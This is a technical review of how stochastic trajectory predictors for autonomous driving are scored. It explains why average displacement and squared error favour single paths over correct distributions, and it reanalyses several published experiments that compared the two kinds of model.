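# Average error and driver uncertainty: how to judge stochastic trajectory predictors for autonomous vehicles

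## Predicting other drivers and measuring the error

Trajectory prediction is the part of autonomous driving that estimates where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A trajectory is the sequence of positions a road user occupies over this period, called the prediction horizon, which is usually 3 to 8 seconds. An autonomous vehicle needs these estimates because it has to commit to its own path before nearby drivers have shown what they will do. Some predictors output one trajectory per road user. Others output a range of possible trajectories with probabilities, since a driver at a junction may turn, stop or carry on. Researchers disagree about how to score the second kind. The usual score is the distance in metres between the predicted trajectory and the one the vehicle actually took, which is simple to apply to a single prediction but much harder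 to apply to a range.

### The task

A predictor receives the past states of the road users in a scene and returns their predicted positions at each step of the horizon. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a past state as at least a pair of coordinates, often with speed and heading. Many predictors also take a detailed map of lane edges, crossings and stop signs, usually cropped to the 50 to 100 metres around the vehicle. The tracks of neighbouring vehicles matter because drivers react to one another. For example, a driver who is cut off may brake hard or swerve into the next lane.

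Benchmarks set how many seconds of past motion a model receives and how many seconds ahead it must predict. One common split of KITTI, an early driving dataset, provides 2 seconds of past motion and requires a prediction of the next 4. Waymo's simulation benchmark is harder, with 1 second of past motion and 8 seconds to predict, according to *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025). Models normally output a list of positions, but some output a manoeuvre (a distinct driving choice, such as keeping lane, turning or yielding) or a grid showing how likely each patch of road is to be occupied. A model can forecast each road user separately or several jointly, so that two predicted cars do not end up in the same gap.

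The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, takes the predictions as input and rules out paths that would lead to a collision. Most systems predict first and then plan around the result. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) warns that this one-way arrangement can make a vehicle overly cautious. Some newer designs let the plan and the predictions influence each other, and others produce both at once. For example, Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows a single model that outputs driving actions alongside predictions for other road users.

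### Why one situation has several futures

A vehicle cannot directly observe what other drivers intend, so it must infer their goals and planned manoeuvres from motion, context and traffic rules (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026). Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a lane whose arrows allow drivers to go straight or turn left. Both futures are plausible until the driver signals or begins to edge left. *IntTrajSim* (2025) notes that drivers approaching a red light may brake early, brake late and stop near the line, or fail to brake at all.

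The outcome of a lane change can depend on two drivers, so even perfect knowledge of one driver's intention would not be enough to predict it. The driver behind in the target lane may yield, or may close the gap and force the driver changing lanes to give up. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* to show how near-identical starting conditions can lead to completely different trajectories.

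Drivers also differ from each other, and the same driver varies from one occasion to the next. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of variation using 109 recorded runs, in which eleven people each followed an autonomous lead car up to 12 times. The lead car repeated the same programme of accelerating, cruising, braking and standing still. Differences between drivers accounted for 75.3% of the residual variance, and variation within drivers accounted for the other 24.7%. In principle, a predictor could reduce the between-driver share by using a long enough record of a car's motion to estimate its driver's style, but one or two seconds of history leave little time for that.

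The ratio is unlikely to hold everywhere. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites earlier work that found the reverse, with car-following fluctuations coming mainly from individual drivers responding inconsistently. Speed may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers' following behaviour varied more between repeated runs at high speed than at low speed. The 11-driver data come from one site, one pair of vehicles and one lead-car programme, and they involve no choice of manoeuvre. The studies all show that the same driver's trajectory can vary even when the situation is the same.

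Prediction researchers also often split this variety into intent uncertainty (which lane the driver is heading for) and control uncertainty (exactly how the car will get there). *MultiPath* (2019), an influential early model, makes this distinction, and *NavWM* (2026) still uses it. Each intent tends to produce a cluster of similar futures, called a mode, and control uncertainty is the spread within that cluster.

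### Uncertainty in the road and ignorance in the model

All of this is uncertainty about the driver. It is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however much more data of the same kind one collects. A model can also be uncertain because its training data included too few similar situations. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more or better training data could remove it.

Li and colleagues estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same task. Each network produced a heat map of where a vehicle would be 3 seconds later. The uncertainty was aleatoric if the maps were similar but spread out, and epistemic if they differed from one another. In one aleatoric case, from drone footage of a junction, the heat map had two separate peaks because turn signals were not visible. In another, a car travelling at 79.2 km/h might or might not overtake a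 much slower one about 21.5 metres ahead in the adjacent lane. Most epistemic cases involved vehicles approaching a motorway exit at high speed. The training data contained no exits, and some predictions put the car off the road.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible given the inputs. Seeing the turn signal would remove most of the doubt in the junction case, but no extra sensor would help with the overtaking car. For scoring, it matters whether the uncertainty is aleatoric, which calls for a wide forecast, or epistemic, which is a gap in the model. A large error on a single recorded trajectory could come from either.

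### Point predictors and stochastic predictors

A point predictor outputs one future trajectory per road user. A stochastic predictor learns a predictive distribution p(y | x), the probabilities it assigns to possible futures y given the observed scene x, and outputs either that distribution or trajectories sampled from it. Two runs on the same input can therefore sample different trajectories. Zhou and colleagues stress that the model's prediction is the distribution, not any one sampled trajectory, and that the recorded trajectory is likewise one draw from an unknown true distribution.

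Five families of model dominate.

- A conditional variational autoencoder adds a hidden variable, z, for whatever the inputs leave open, such as whether a driver will yield. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) describes its three parts: a recognition network that estimates z from the past and the recorded future during training, a prior network that estimates z from the past alone, and a generation network that turns z and the past into a trajectory. Different values of z give different futures, and *IntTrajSim* allows 25 of them.
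- A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random noise and the scene into a trajectory, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated trajectories from recorded ones. Winter, Vivekanandan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, rate adversarial networks and variational autoencoders alike as fast to run but unstable to train. One such instability is mode collapse, where a model that should give several modes produces only one.
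- A mixture model outputs a list of candidate trajectories, with a probability for each and a bell-shaped spread around every point along it. *MultiPath* started from a fixed set of typical paths. Most of those fitted any given scene badly, so *MultiPath++* (2021) learns its starting points during training.
- A diffusion model learns to undo noise that the training procedure adds to recorded trajectories. To predict, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps, which makes it slow. Flow matching, the method behind *TrajFlow* (2025), instead learns a velocity field that carries random noise to realistic trajectories.
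- An autoregressive model builds the trajectory step by step, drawing each movement from probabilities that depend on the movements before it. MotionLM, which *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) calls a pioneering effort, cuts motion into discrete tokens and predicts several road users together, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) follows the same design.

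### Measuring error in metres

Write y(t) for a vehicle's actual position at step t, ŷ(t) for the predicted position, and T for the last step of the horizon. The bars ‖ ‖ denote straight-line distance. Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) for one trajectory are:

ADE = (1/T) × [‖ŷ(1) − y(1)‖ + … + ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖]

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

A prediction that is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps has an average displacement error (ADE) of 2 metres and a final displacement error (FDE) of 3 metres. Benchmarks average these figures over many vehicles.

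Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the distances before averaging. For n vehicles at a given step, where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of vehicle i:

RMSE = √[(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Squaring gives large misses more weight. If one prediction is off by 1 metre and another by 7, the average distance is 4 metres and the RMSE is 5.

Each formula compares one predicted path with one actual path. A stochastic predictor supplies many predicted paths, so the evaluator has to decide which of them to compare, and there are three common choices:

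- the error of the most probable trajectory, which ignores the rest;
- the average error over samples or, for a model that lists candidates, the average weighted by their probabilities;
- the error of whichever of K trajectories came closest to the actual one, or best-of-K error, written minADE or minFDE.

Suppose a car approaches the lane with the two arrows, and a model gives three candidate trajectories. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

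| Candidate | Probability | ADE if the car turns left | ADE if it goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.6 | 6 m | 1 m |
| Left turn | 0.3 | 1 m | 6 m |
| Braking | 0.1 | 4 m | 5 m |

If the car turns left, the most probable trajectory is wrong by 6 metres. The average error, weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.3 metres, and ten samples in exactly those proportions would give the same figure. The closest of the three trajectories is wrong by 1 metre. The same forecast therefore has an ADE of 6, 4.3 or 1 metre, depending on which error is reported. If the car goes straight, the three figures are 1, 2.9 and 1 metre, and the average is the largest.

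The choice can also reorder real models. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction*, working at Uber's self-driving group, reported all three readings for the same predictors over a 6-second horizon. Their own model, GoalNet, derives candidate routes from the map. It came in one version with a single timing per route (1T) and another with two (2T), and they compared both with MultiPath and with MTP, a model that always outputs three trajectories. These are the ADE figures, in metres, on Uber's internal data:

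| Model | Trajectories per vehicle | Most probable | Weighted average | Closest of 3 | Closest of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoalNet-1T | 2.8 on average | 2.27 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 1.79 |
| GoalNet-2T | 5.6 on average | 2.53 | 2.79 | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| MTP | 3 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MultiPath | 64 | 2.91 | 3.33 | 1.78 | 1.14 |

GoalNet-1T ranks best of the four when judged by its most probable trajectory or by its weighted average, but worst when judged by the closest of 3 or 10 trajectories. MultiPath moves from last place to first when the evaluator keeps only the closest of 10. This is partly because MultiPath has 64 trajectories to draw on, while GoalNet-1T usually has about three, and the closest-of-K measure does not depend on how probable the closest trajectory was. The reversal was less complete on nuScenes, a public dataset, where MultiPath overtook GoalNet-1T at 10 trajectories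 but stayed behind GoalNet-2T.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring What Matters* that evaluation still relies on the displacement errors ADE and FDE, although a good predictor should also capture every direction in which a neighbour might move. Other scores, such as negative log-likelihood and the energy score, assess the whole distribution. Published ADE figures are hard to compare because the same model on the same data can score 1.14 or 2.91 metres, depending on how ADE is defined. A figure therefore means little without the definition used and, for best-of-K, the value of K.

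## Why a correct distribution can have a larger average error

A stochastic predictor can give every manoeuvre exactly the right probability and still have a larger average error than a model that always outputs the same path. This follows from how distances are averaged, so it can happen with any type of model, even with perfect data. A junction with two possible outcomes is enough to show this.

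### A junction with two outcomes

Suppose that in a given situation 70% of drivers go straight on and 30% turn, and that a few seconds later the two groups are 10 metres apart. To keep the sums short, assume that all drivers who choose the same manoeuvre reach the same endpoint. Here are four forecasts of that endpoint, with their expected errors:

| Forecast | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
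|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 3.0 m | 30 m² |
| Always turn | 7.0 m | 70 m² |
| The mean point | 4.2 m | 21 m² |
| One draw from the true distribution | 4.2 m | 42 m² |

"Always straight" is right for 70% of drivers and 10 metres out for the rest, so its average error is 3 metres. The mean point lies on the line between the two endpoints, 3 metres from the straight one and 7 metres from the turning one. Its expected distance from the driver's actual endpoint is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 metres, and its expected squared distance is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21 square metres.

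The last row shows a perfect stochastic predictor. It outputs "straight" 70% of the time and "turn" 30% of the time, but it cannot match its draws to individual drivers. A draw differs from the driver's actual choice with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and each mismatch produces an error of 10 metres, so the expected error is 4.2 metres. Zhang and colleagues' "expected ADE", which weights each candidate's error by its probability, gives the same number.

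The correct distribution therefore has a 40% larger average error than "always straight" when measured by distance, and twice the average error of the mean point when measured by squared distance. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) describes the weighted average as "overly pessimistic" because it can include the error of far-off trajectories that the driver might have taken but did not.

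Understating the chance of a turn lowers the error. If a model gives the turn a probability q, its expected distance is 3 + 4q metres. The true value, q = 0.3, gives 4.2 metres. A model with q = 0.1 gets 3.4 metres, and one that leaves out the turn gets 3.0 metres.

### Where the extra squared error comes from

For squared error, a short derivation covers every case. Let X be a trajectory sampled from the model and Y the trajectory the driver actually takes, each written as one long list of coordinates. Let m be the mean of the model's trajectories and μ the mean of the trajectories that drivers really take in this situation. E stands for the average over many repetitions. The spread of each distribution is its average squared distance from its own mean:

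V(X) = E‖X − m‖² and V(Y) = E‖Y − μ‖²

The difference between the sample and the outcome splits into three parts:

X − Y = (m − μ) + (X − m) − (Y − μ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part, plus cross terms that multiply one part by another. The cross terms average to zero. X − m and Y − μ each average to zero by definition, and they are independent of each other because the model draws its sample without seeing the future. Only the squares remain:

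E‖X − Y‖² = ‖m − μ‖² + V(X) + V(Y)

The term ‖m − μ‖² is the squared distance between the centre of the forecast and the centre of real behaviour. V(Y) is the aleatoric uncertainty about the driver, which no forecaster using the same inputs can reduce. V(X) is the spread of the model's forecast. It is added whatever the value of V(Y), so it increases the total even when the forecast's spread matches reality.

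A point predictor has V(X) = 0. Its best choice is the true mean path, m = μ, which leaves an expected squared error of V(Y). A perfect sampler also has m = μ, but V(X) = V(Y), so its expected squared error is 2V(Y), twice that of the mean path. Its RMSE is therefore √2 times as large, or about 41% higher. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), a paper on image restoration, proves the same factor of two for a method that samples from the true distribution of images instead of outputting their average.

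In the junction example, V(Y) is 21 square metres. "Always straight" is 3 metres from the mean, so its expected squared error is 9 + 0 + 21 = 30 square metres. One draw from the true distribution has an expected squared error of 0 + 21 + 21 = 42 square metres.

By the same formula, a perfect sampler beats a point predictor only when the point predictor's squared distance from the true mean exceeds V(Y). In the example, the two tie at a distance of √21, or about 4.6 metres. A model could predict a point that far from the average endpoint, in any direction, and have the same RMSE as a model with the exact probabilities.

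Benchmarks average over many scenes, so the gap between the two kinds of forecast is the average of V(Y) across those scenes. Scenes in which the driver has no real choice add almost nothing to the gap. If nine scenes in ten were perfectly predictable and the tenth were this junction, the mean squared error would be 2.1 square metres for the mean path and 4.2 for the perfect sampler, and all of that error would come from the junction.

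A stochastic model can still have a smaller average error than a deterministic rival if the centre of its distribution is much more accurate than the rival's prediction. However, the spread of the distribution increases the expected error of a single draw, even when the distribution is correct. *FlowATC* (2026), which predicts aircraft paths, reports that single draws from its generative models did not outperform deterministic baselines and treats this as "expected rather than a failure mode".

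### Plain distance and the median path

ADE averages distances without squaring them, so the decomposition above does not apply to it, and a different single forecast minimizes the expected error. For a single number, that forecast is the median. For a position on the road, it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest probability-weighted average distance to the possible outcomes. ADE adds up the distances at each time step separately, so the best single trajectory is a median path, which takes the geometric median at every step.

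When more than half of all drivers reach the same point, that point is the geometric median, which minimises expected distance. In the example, "always straight" therefore has the lowest expected distance, at 3.0 metres, while the mean point has the lowest squared error. Switching from RMSE to ADE changes which single path is best, but a perfect sampler still does worse than that path.

How much worse has a limit, which follows from the triangle inequality: going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Let a be the median path, and let d(X, Y) be the ADE between two trajectories. Then, for any sample and any outcome:

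d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, a) + d(a, Y)

The inequality still holds after averaging both sides. For a perfect sampler, X and Y have the same distribution, so the two terms on the right have the same average, the expected error of the median path. A perfect sampler's average distance is therefore at most twice that of the best single path.

*On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2012) traces this result to 1960s work on nearest-neighbour classification and presents it as a game between two forecasters. Bob sees one past outcome and uses it as his prediction, while Alice may see as many as she likes. Under plain distance, squared error and many other measures, Alice can at best halve Bob's expected error. A perfect sampler is in Bob's position, because its output has the same distribution as the path of another driver in an identical situation.

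The ratio can fall anywhere between one and two. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, Gneiting's formula gives √2 for plain distance. With two sharp outcomes, as at the junction, the ratio is twice the probability of the more common manoeuvre. It is 1.4 for a 70/30 split and 1 for an even split, where the sampler has no disadvantage. If 95% of drivers go straight, the ratio is 1.9, with expected distances of 0.95 metres for the sampler and 0.5 metres for "always straight". The sampler's proportional disadvantage is therefore largest when the alternative manoeuvre is rare, although the difference in metres is small.

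By this limit, a stochastic predictor's distribution must be wrong if its average distance is more than twice that of some single-path model working from the same inputs. A smaller ratio is very weak evidence that the distribution is right. At the junction the limit is 6 metres, and by the formula 3 + 4q a model reaches it only when it gives the turn a 75% chance. A model that gave the turn a 60% chance, when 30% of drivers make it, would average 5.4 metres and stay under the limit. A model that always predicted "straight" would also stay under it, with a ratio of exactly 1.

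The limit assumes that both predictors have the same inputs. Gneiting points out that a gap of more than 100% may mean that the forecasters had different information. If the point predictor receives turn-signal data and the sampler does not, the sampler may exceed the limit even if its distribution is correct given its inputs. The limit also applies to expected errors, so a ratio slightly above two on a small set of scenes could be due to chance.

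### Compromise paths that no driver takes

The mean point at the junction is 3 metres from where the straight-going drivers end up and 7 metres from where the turning drivers do. No driver in the example goes there, and on a real road it could be on the kerb at the corner or the verge between the main road and a slip road. But always predicting the mean point gives half the expected squared error of a forecast that samples the drivers' actual endpoints in the right proportions.

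Early neural predictors behaved this way. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows a model that, when limited to one trajectory, predicted roughly the average of going straight and turning right. When the researchers allowed it two trajectories, one went straight and the other turned. The paper also cites earlier work which found that scoring only the most probable trajectory favours single-path models because they are optimised directly for average error, even though their trajectories are unrealistic.

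A median path is less likely to fall between the possible outcomes, but it still can. When there are two sharply defined outcomes and one is more common, the median path follows the more common one. When there are three, it can fall between them. Suppose drivers are equally likely to reach any of three endpoints, each 10 metres from the other two. The geometric median is the centre of the triangle, 5.8 metres from every endpoint. Always choosing one of the endpoints gives an expected distance of 6.7 metres, and so does a perfect sampler.

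*Shifts* (2021), which introduced a large driving dataset from Yandex, illustrates this with a T-junction where drivers can only go left or right. According to the paper, the model with the best probability-weighted ADE would predict going straight. This is clearly right for squared error, but the case for plain distance is weaker. The paper's numerical example has two equally likely outcomes, at −10 and +10, each with a small bell-shaped spread. It reports an error of 201.5 for a forecast of both outcomes and 101.5 for a forecast of zero. The paper labels these figures as weighted ADE, but they are evidently squared errors, because no typical distance in the example is above about 20. The plain distances would be about 10.4 and 10.0. The forecast of zero still has the lower error, but only slightly, and if one direction were clearly more popular, the median would move to that side.

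### Scoring the average of the samples

An evaluator could instead draw many trajectories, average them into one path and measure that path's error. This removes most of the error that sampling adds. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the expected squared error of the model's mean path is ‖m − μ‖² + V(Y), with no V(X) term. Scoring the mean path compares models' means fairly but ignores their spread. If their means agree, a model with the right spread scores the same as one with ten times that spread or none at all.

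With a finite number of samples, a little of the penalty survives. The average of M independent samples has a spread of V(X)/M, so the expected squared error is:

‖m − μ‖² + V(X)/M + V(Y)

For a perfect sampler, the expected squared error of the average of M draws is (1 + 1/M) × V(Y). At the junction, this error falls from 42 square metres with one draw to 23.3 with nine, close to the 21 square metres from predicting the true mean.

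Weather forecasts can be used to check this formula on real data. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, ran a stochastic weather model nine times from each starting point. If the runs are statistically indistinguishable from the real weather, the RMSE of one run should be √(2M/(M + 1)) times that of the average of all M runs, or 1.34 times for M = 9. Five days ahead, the measured ratio was between 1.33 and 1.35 for every weather variable they tested. The same model's RMSE is therefore about a third higher when the evaluator scores one run instead of the average of nine.

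The leftover term V(X)/M is small, but it still pushes a model toward less spread if developers use it for training. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) examines a proposal to prevent mode collapse by training on the error of the averaged samples. One implementation averaged eight samples per image, so the penalty on spread was still an eighth of what it would be under single-sample scoring. The paper proves that this training objective encourages mode collapse for any finite number of samples, and reports the same effect in experiments on MRI scans. It also notes that rewarding variance could cancel the leftover penalty. The energy score, which evaluates whole distributions, also contains a term that rewards spread.

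Sometimes the averaged error does respond to a parameter that controls randomness, but only because the parameter also changes the average behavior. Zhou and colleagues studied a car-following model in which the time gap a driver wants to keep varies at random between a lower and an upper limit. Widening this range from a fixed lower limit also raises the average gap. They generated data with a lower limit of 0.6 seconds and a width of 0.73 seconds, then fitted the width with the lower limit fixed at an incorrect 0.7 seconds. To keep the average gap right, the width would have to shrink to 0.53 seconds. The median of 50 fits was 0.546 seconds. The fitted width had compensated for the error in the lower limit, so it was a poor measure of how much drivers vary.

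### What training on these errors removes

Developers often train models on the same errors that they report. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the error, so it builds any quirk of the scoring into the model. Under the decomposition, if the parameters can change the spread without changing the mean, reducing the spread always lowers the expected squared error.

Averaging the errors of individual runs adds the variance of a model's random part to the error of its deterministic part, so minimising the total turns a stochastic model into a deterministic one. *On the calibration of stochastic car following models* (2023) derived this result for simulated driving. Zhou and colleagues, who call it variance collapse, extended it to any distribution with finite variance.

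They also tested it on artificial data in which they knew the right answer. Their model combined a standard car-following formula with random noise in the acceleration, and they set the true noise intensity to 0.47. They then estimated it from the simulated trajectories 50 times by each of several methods:

| What the fitting procedure minimised | Median estimate of noise (true value 0.47) | Interquartile range |
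|---|---|---|
| Average error of single runs | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Error of the averaged run | 0.275 | 0.486 |

Minimising the average error of single runs removed the noise every time or almost every time. Minimising the error of the averaged run gave noise estimates that varied over a range wider than the true value. This is expected because that score barely depends on the spread. An exact likelihood method was able to estimate the noise, giving a median of 0.468, but it had the true values of the other parameters and error-free vehicle states.

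In the recorded drives described earlier, eleven people followed an autonomous lead car. The researchers held back each of the 109 runs in turn, fitted the noise on other runs, and checked the forecast against the held-back run. When the fit minimised the average error of single runs, bands that should have contained 90% of the held-back positions contained 0.1% of them. Errors in the model's central path caused part of this failure, but the bands had no width, so they could not cover those errors or the drivers' real variation.

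For plain distance, whether collapse is inevitable depends on what the model can change. *Shifts* proves that it is inevitable for a model that can choose any set of trajectories and any probabilities. Each trajectory contributes separately to the probability-weighted ADE, so the same median path is best for all of them, and the optimal model always outputs that path. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious because most simulators have a fixed structure, and a parameter that changes the spread may also change the centre. They demonstrate collapse under plain distance only for bell-shaped forecasts that are already centred correctly, and do not claim that it occurs for every loss and model family.

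Developers of generative adversarial networks for images had met this problem some years earlier. They commonly added a squared or absolute error term to stabilise training, and several noticed that their generators then ignored the random input that was supposed to produce variety. Lee, Ha and Kim (2019), in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation*, explained this with the same decomposition. The error includes the generator's own variance, so training removes that variance. When they trained a model with both the adversarial and error terms to turn label maps into street scenes, different random inputs gave almost identical pictures. They restored variety by comparing the mean and variance of a group of samples with the data, instead of requiring each sample to match the one recorded image.

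A model built without a random input also loses variation, because training on squared error pulls its single output towards the average of all the outcomes consistent with its input. In the weather study, a deterministic predecessor trained on squared error retained 36% of the real power in precipitation patterns at the finest scales, compared with 86% for the stochastic model. The two models also differed in architecture and time step, but McGibbon and colleagues retrained the stochastic model on squared error without its random input and again got smoother, less realistic rainfall. This smoothing is analogous to predicting a path that runs between two lanes.

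A developer who needs one low-error path can compute it from a predicted distribution instead of training a model to output it. Knowing that 70% of drivers go straight and 30% turn is enough to work out both the median endpoint and the mean point, but the 30% cannot be recovered from a prediction of "always straight". In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) train a model to predict the distribution, draw samples from it, and then search for the output endpoints with the smallest expected error against those samples. For a single endpoint, this is the geometric median. On Waymo's benchmark, where a model may output six trajectories, the search cut one model's best-of-six final error from 1.22 to 1.02 metres without retraining. It made the same error considerably worse for QCNet, an existing predictor, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch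 between QCNet's predicted distribution and the way vehicles move on curves.

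## The case for average error, and the experiments that tested it

In theory, a model that samples from several possible futures will usually have a larger average error than one that outputs a single well-chosen path. Three experiments published in 2017 and 2018 compared the two kinds of model on recorded traffic. In one, the model that predicted several futures did worse, in another it did much better, and in the third the result depended on how many samples the evaluator looked at. Each team used a different rule for turning several predicted futures into a single error figure, and these differences explain much of the disagreement.

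### DESIRE: a random sample against a single path

In *DESIRE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2017) built a predictor around a conditional variational autoencoder. They tested it on KITTI, which gave them about 2,500 training examples, and on the Stanford Drone Dataset, a set of aerial videos of a university campus. The models received up to 2 seconds of past motion and predicted the next 4. The reported error is final displacement error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions at 4 seconds.

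The rival point predictors were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The researchers trained them to output the path with the smallest distance error.

| Prediction scored | KITTI (metres) | Stanford Drone (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Single path, from past motion | 3.86 | 9.54 |
| One random sample, from past motion | 6.16 | 14.82 |
| Closest of 5 random samples | 3.07 | 9.65 |
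| Single path, from past motion, scene and neighbours | 4.29 | 8.80 |
| DESIRE's top-ranked trajectory, same inputs | 4.45 | 10.65 |

One random sample had a 60% larger error than the single path on KITTI and 55% larger on the drone data, and it did worse than a simple linear fit on both. Lee and colleagues attribute this to training, because the single-path network directly minimises distance.

That explanation agrees with the decomposition, and both ratios are below the limit of two for a correct distribution. But a badly trained generator could produce the same ratios. The generator's hidden variable reflects the recorded future during training but comes from a fixed bell-shaped distribution during testing. If the two distributions differ, the samples can be wrong even when the driver's behaviour was easy to predict. The experiment does not distinguish this fault from real uncertainty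 about the driver.

The random sample was wrong only slightly more often than the single path. On KITTI, 65% of samples and 62% of single paths were more than 1 metre off after 4 seconds. The large difference in average error therefore came mainly from the size of the misses. This would be expected if samples sometimes followed the wrong manoeuvre, though erratic samples could also explain it.

The figure of 3.07 metres depends on hindsight. The researchers drew 50 samples, took five of them without ranking them, and scored whichever came closest to the actual position. They concluded that the improvement over the single path "confirms the multi-modal nature of the prediction problem". However, picking the closest of five reduces the error of any forecast with some spread, including one with a single broad cluster. On the drone data, the closest of five samples was no better than the single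 path.

DESIRE also has a ranking module, which scores the samples without access to the outcome and then refines them. A vehicle could use the top-ranked trajectory, so this is a fairer comparison. On KITTI, that trajectory had an error of 4.45 metres, against 4.29 metres for the single-path network with the same inputs. Ranking and refinement had removed most of the error that random sampling added, but the single-path network was still slightly more accurate, and its lead was wider on the drone data.

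### Manoeuvre classes on two US freeways

*Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) made a cleaner comparison between two versions of almost the same network. Both used 3 seconds of past motion to predict the next 5 seconds, on NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle tracks from the US-101 and I-80 freeways. One version output a single bell-shaped distribution for each future position. The other output six, one for each combination of a lateral manoeuvre (keeping lane, changing left or changing right) and a longitudinal one (normal driving or braking), and gave each combination a probability.

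Adding the manoeuvres worsened the RMSE at 5 seconds by about 3%, from 4.37 to 4.52 metres, but improved the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 4.51 to 4.22. The NLL is a penalty that grows as a model assigns less probability density to what happened. With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.29 means that the six-manoeuvre version gave the vehicles' actual positions about a third more density, as a geometric average.

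For the six-manoeuvre version, the RMSE measures the error of only the most probable manoeuvre's path. That path is not drawn at random, so sampling variance cannot explain the increase. Deo and Trivedi suggest that misclassified manoeuvres are part of the cause. If the model assigns the highest probability to keeping lane and the driver changes lane, the whole distance between the two paths counts as error.

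Even a perfect classifier would have this error, because drivers sometimes choose the less likely option. This is why "always straight" had a larger squared error than the mean point at the 70/30 junction. We therefore can't tell from the RMSE whether the model misjudged the probabilities or the driver made an unusual choice.

In Deo and Trivedi's example of a misleading average, a driver may overtake the vehicle in front on the left or the right. The average of the two paths stays in the original lane and accelerates towards that vehicle.

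The difference of 0.15 metres is small, and the paper gives only one result per model, so chance differences in training could explain some of it. A later test on the same dataset seems to show a difference in the same direction. In *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Hasan, Solernou and colleagues (2021) ran three networks with and without a manoeuvre module. For Deo and Trivedi's network, the two RMSE figures at 5 seconds were 3.87 and 4.11 metres. The table lists the lower figure for the version with the module, but the labels appear to be swapped, because Hasan and colleagues write that the module did not improve the RMSE, and their later tables give 3.87 metres for the network without it. If so, the module raised the error of all three networks by between 6% and 9%. They did not report NLL, so their test does not show whether the distributions improved.

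### Three trajectories instead of one

The largest of the early experiments gave the opposite result. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, by Henggang Cui and colleagues at Uber, used 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, or 7.8 million data points, each recording one moving road user at one moment. The network produced up to four trajectories over 6 seconds, with a probability for each. In each training example, the researchers corrected only the trajectory closest to the recorded one and raised its probability, so different trajectories could specialise in different manoeuvres.

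Cui and colleagues' network had an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.54 metres when it predicted one trajectory and 0.94 metres when it predicted three, a reduction of 39%. They calculated the three-trajectory figure by discarding every trajectory with a probability below 0.2 and scoring whichever of the rest was closest to the actual path, whereas the single-trajectory network was scored on its only prediction.

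They wanted to avoid favouring single-path models, and the filtered score also agreed better with what they had observed on their vehicles, although they published no measurements of that agreement. The filter stops a model from gaining credit for a path it considers very unlikely. But a model that gives each of its three trajectories a probability of one third keeps all three, and is still scored only on whichever turns out to be closest to the actual path.

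The paper doesn't report the error of the most probable trajectory, so we don't know how much of the 0.60-metre gain came from hindsight. The share may be large, because hindsight lowered the same model's ADE by 0.98 metres in Zhang and colleagues' later comparison, where the model is called MTP. That is more than the whole gain in the 2018 experiment, although the two studies used different data.

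The errors by direction also suggest that the gain had little to do with turns. The error along the direction of travel fell from 1.45 to 0.82 metres, while the sideways error fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. Cui and colleagues noticed that a fourth trajectory often split "straight on" into a fast and a slow version, with similar splits on straight roads far from junctions. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from picking the trajectory with the right speed afterwards.

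They also trained a three-trajectory network to minimise the probability-weighted ADE. Under the same lenient scoring rule, its ADE was 1.54 metres, the same as for one trajectory. Only one of its three trajectories was useful, so choosing the best one in hindsight did not reduce the error. *Shifts* later proved that this collapse occurs in an idealised model.

### Errors in metres

One argument for average error is that people can understand it. Deo and Trivedi call RMSE "a tangible measure" and concede that NLL values have no direct physical meaning. An engineer can compare an error of 1.5 metres with the width of a lane, but can't make a similar physical comparison for an NLL of 4.22.

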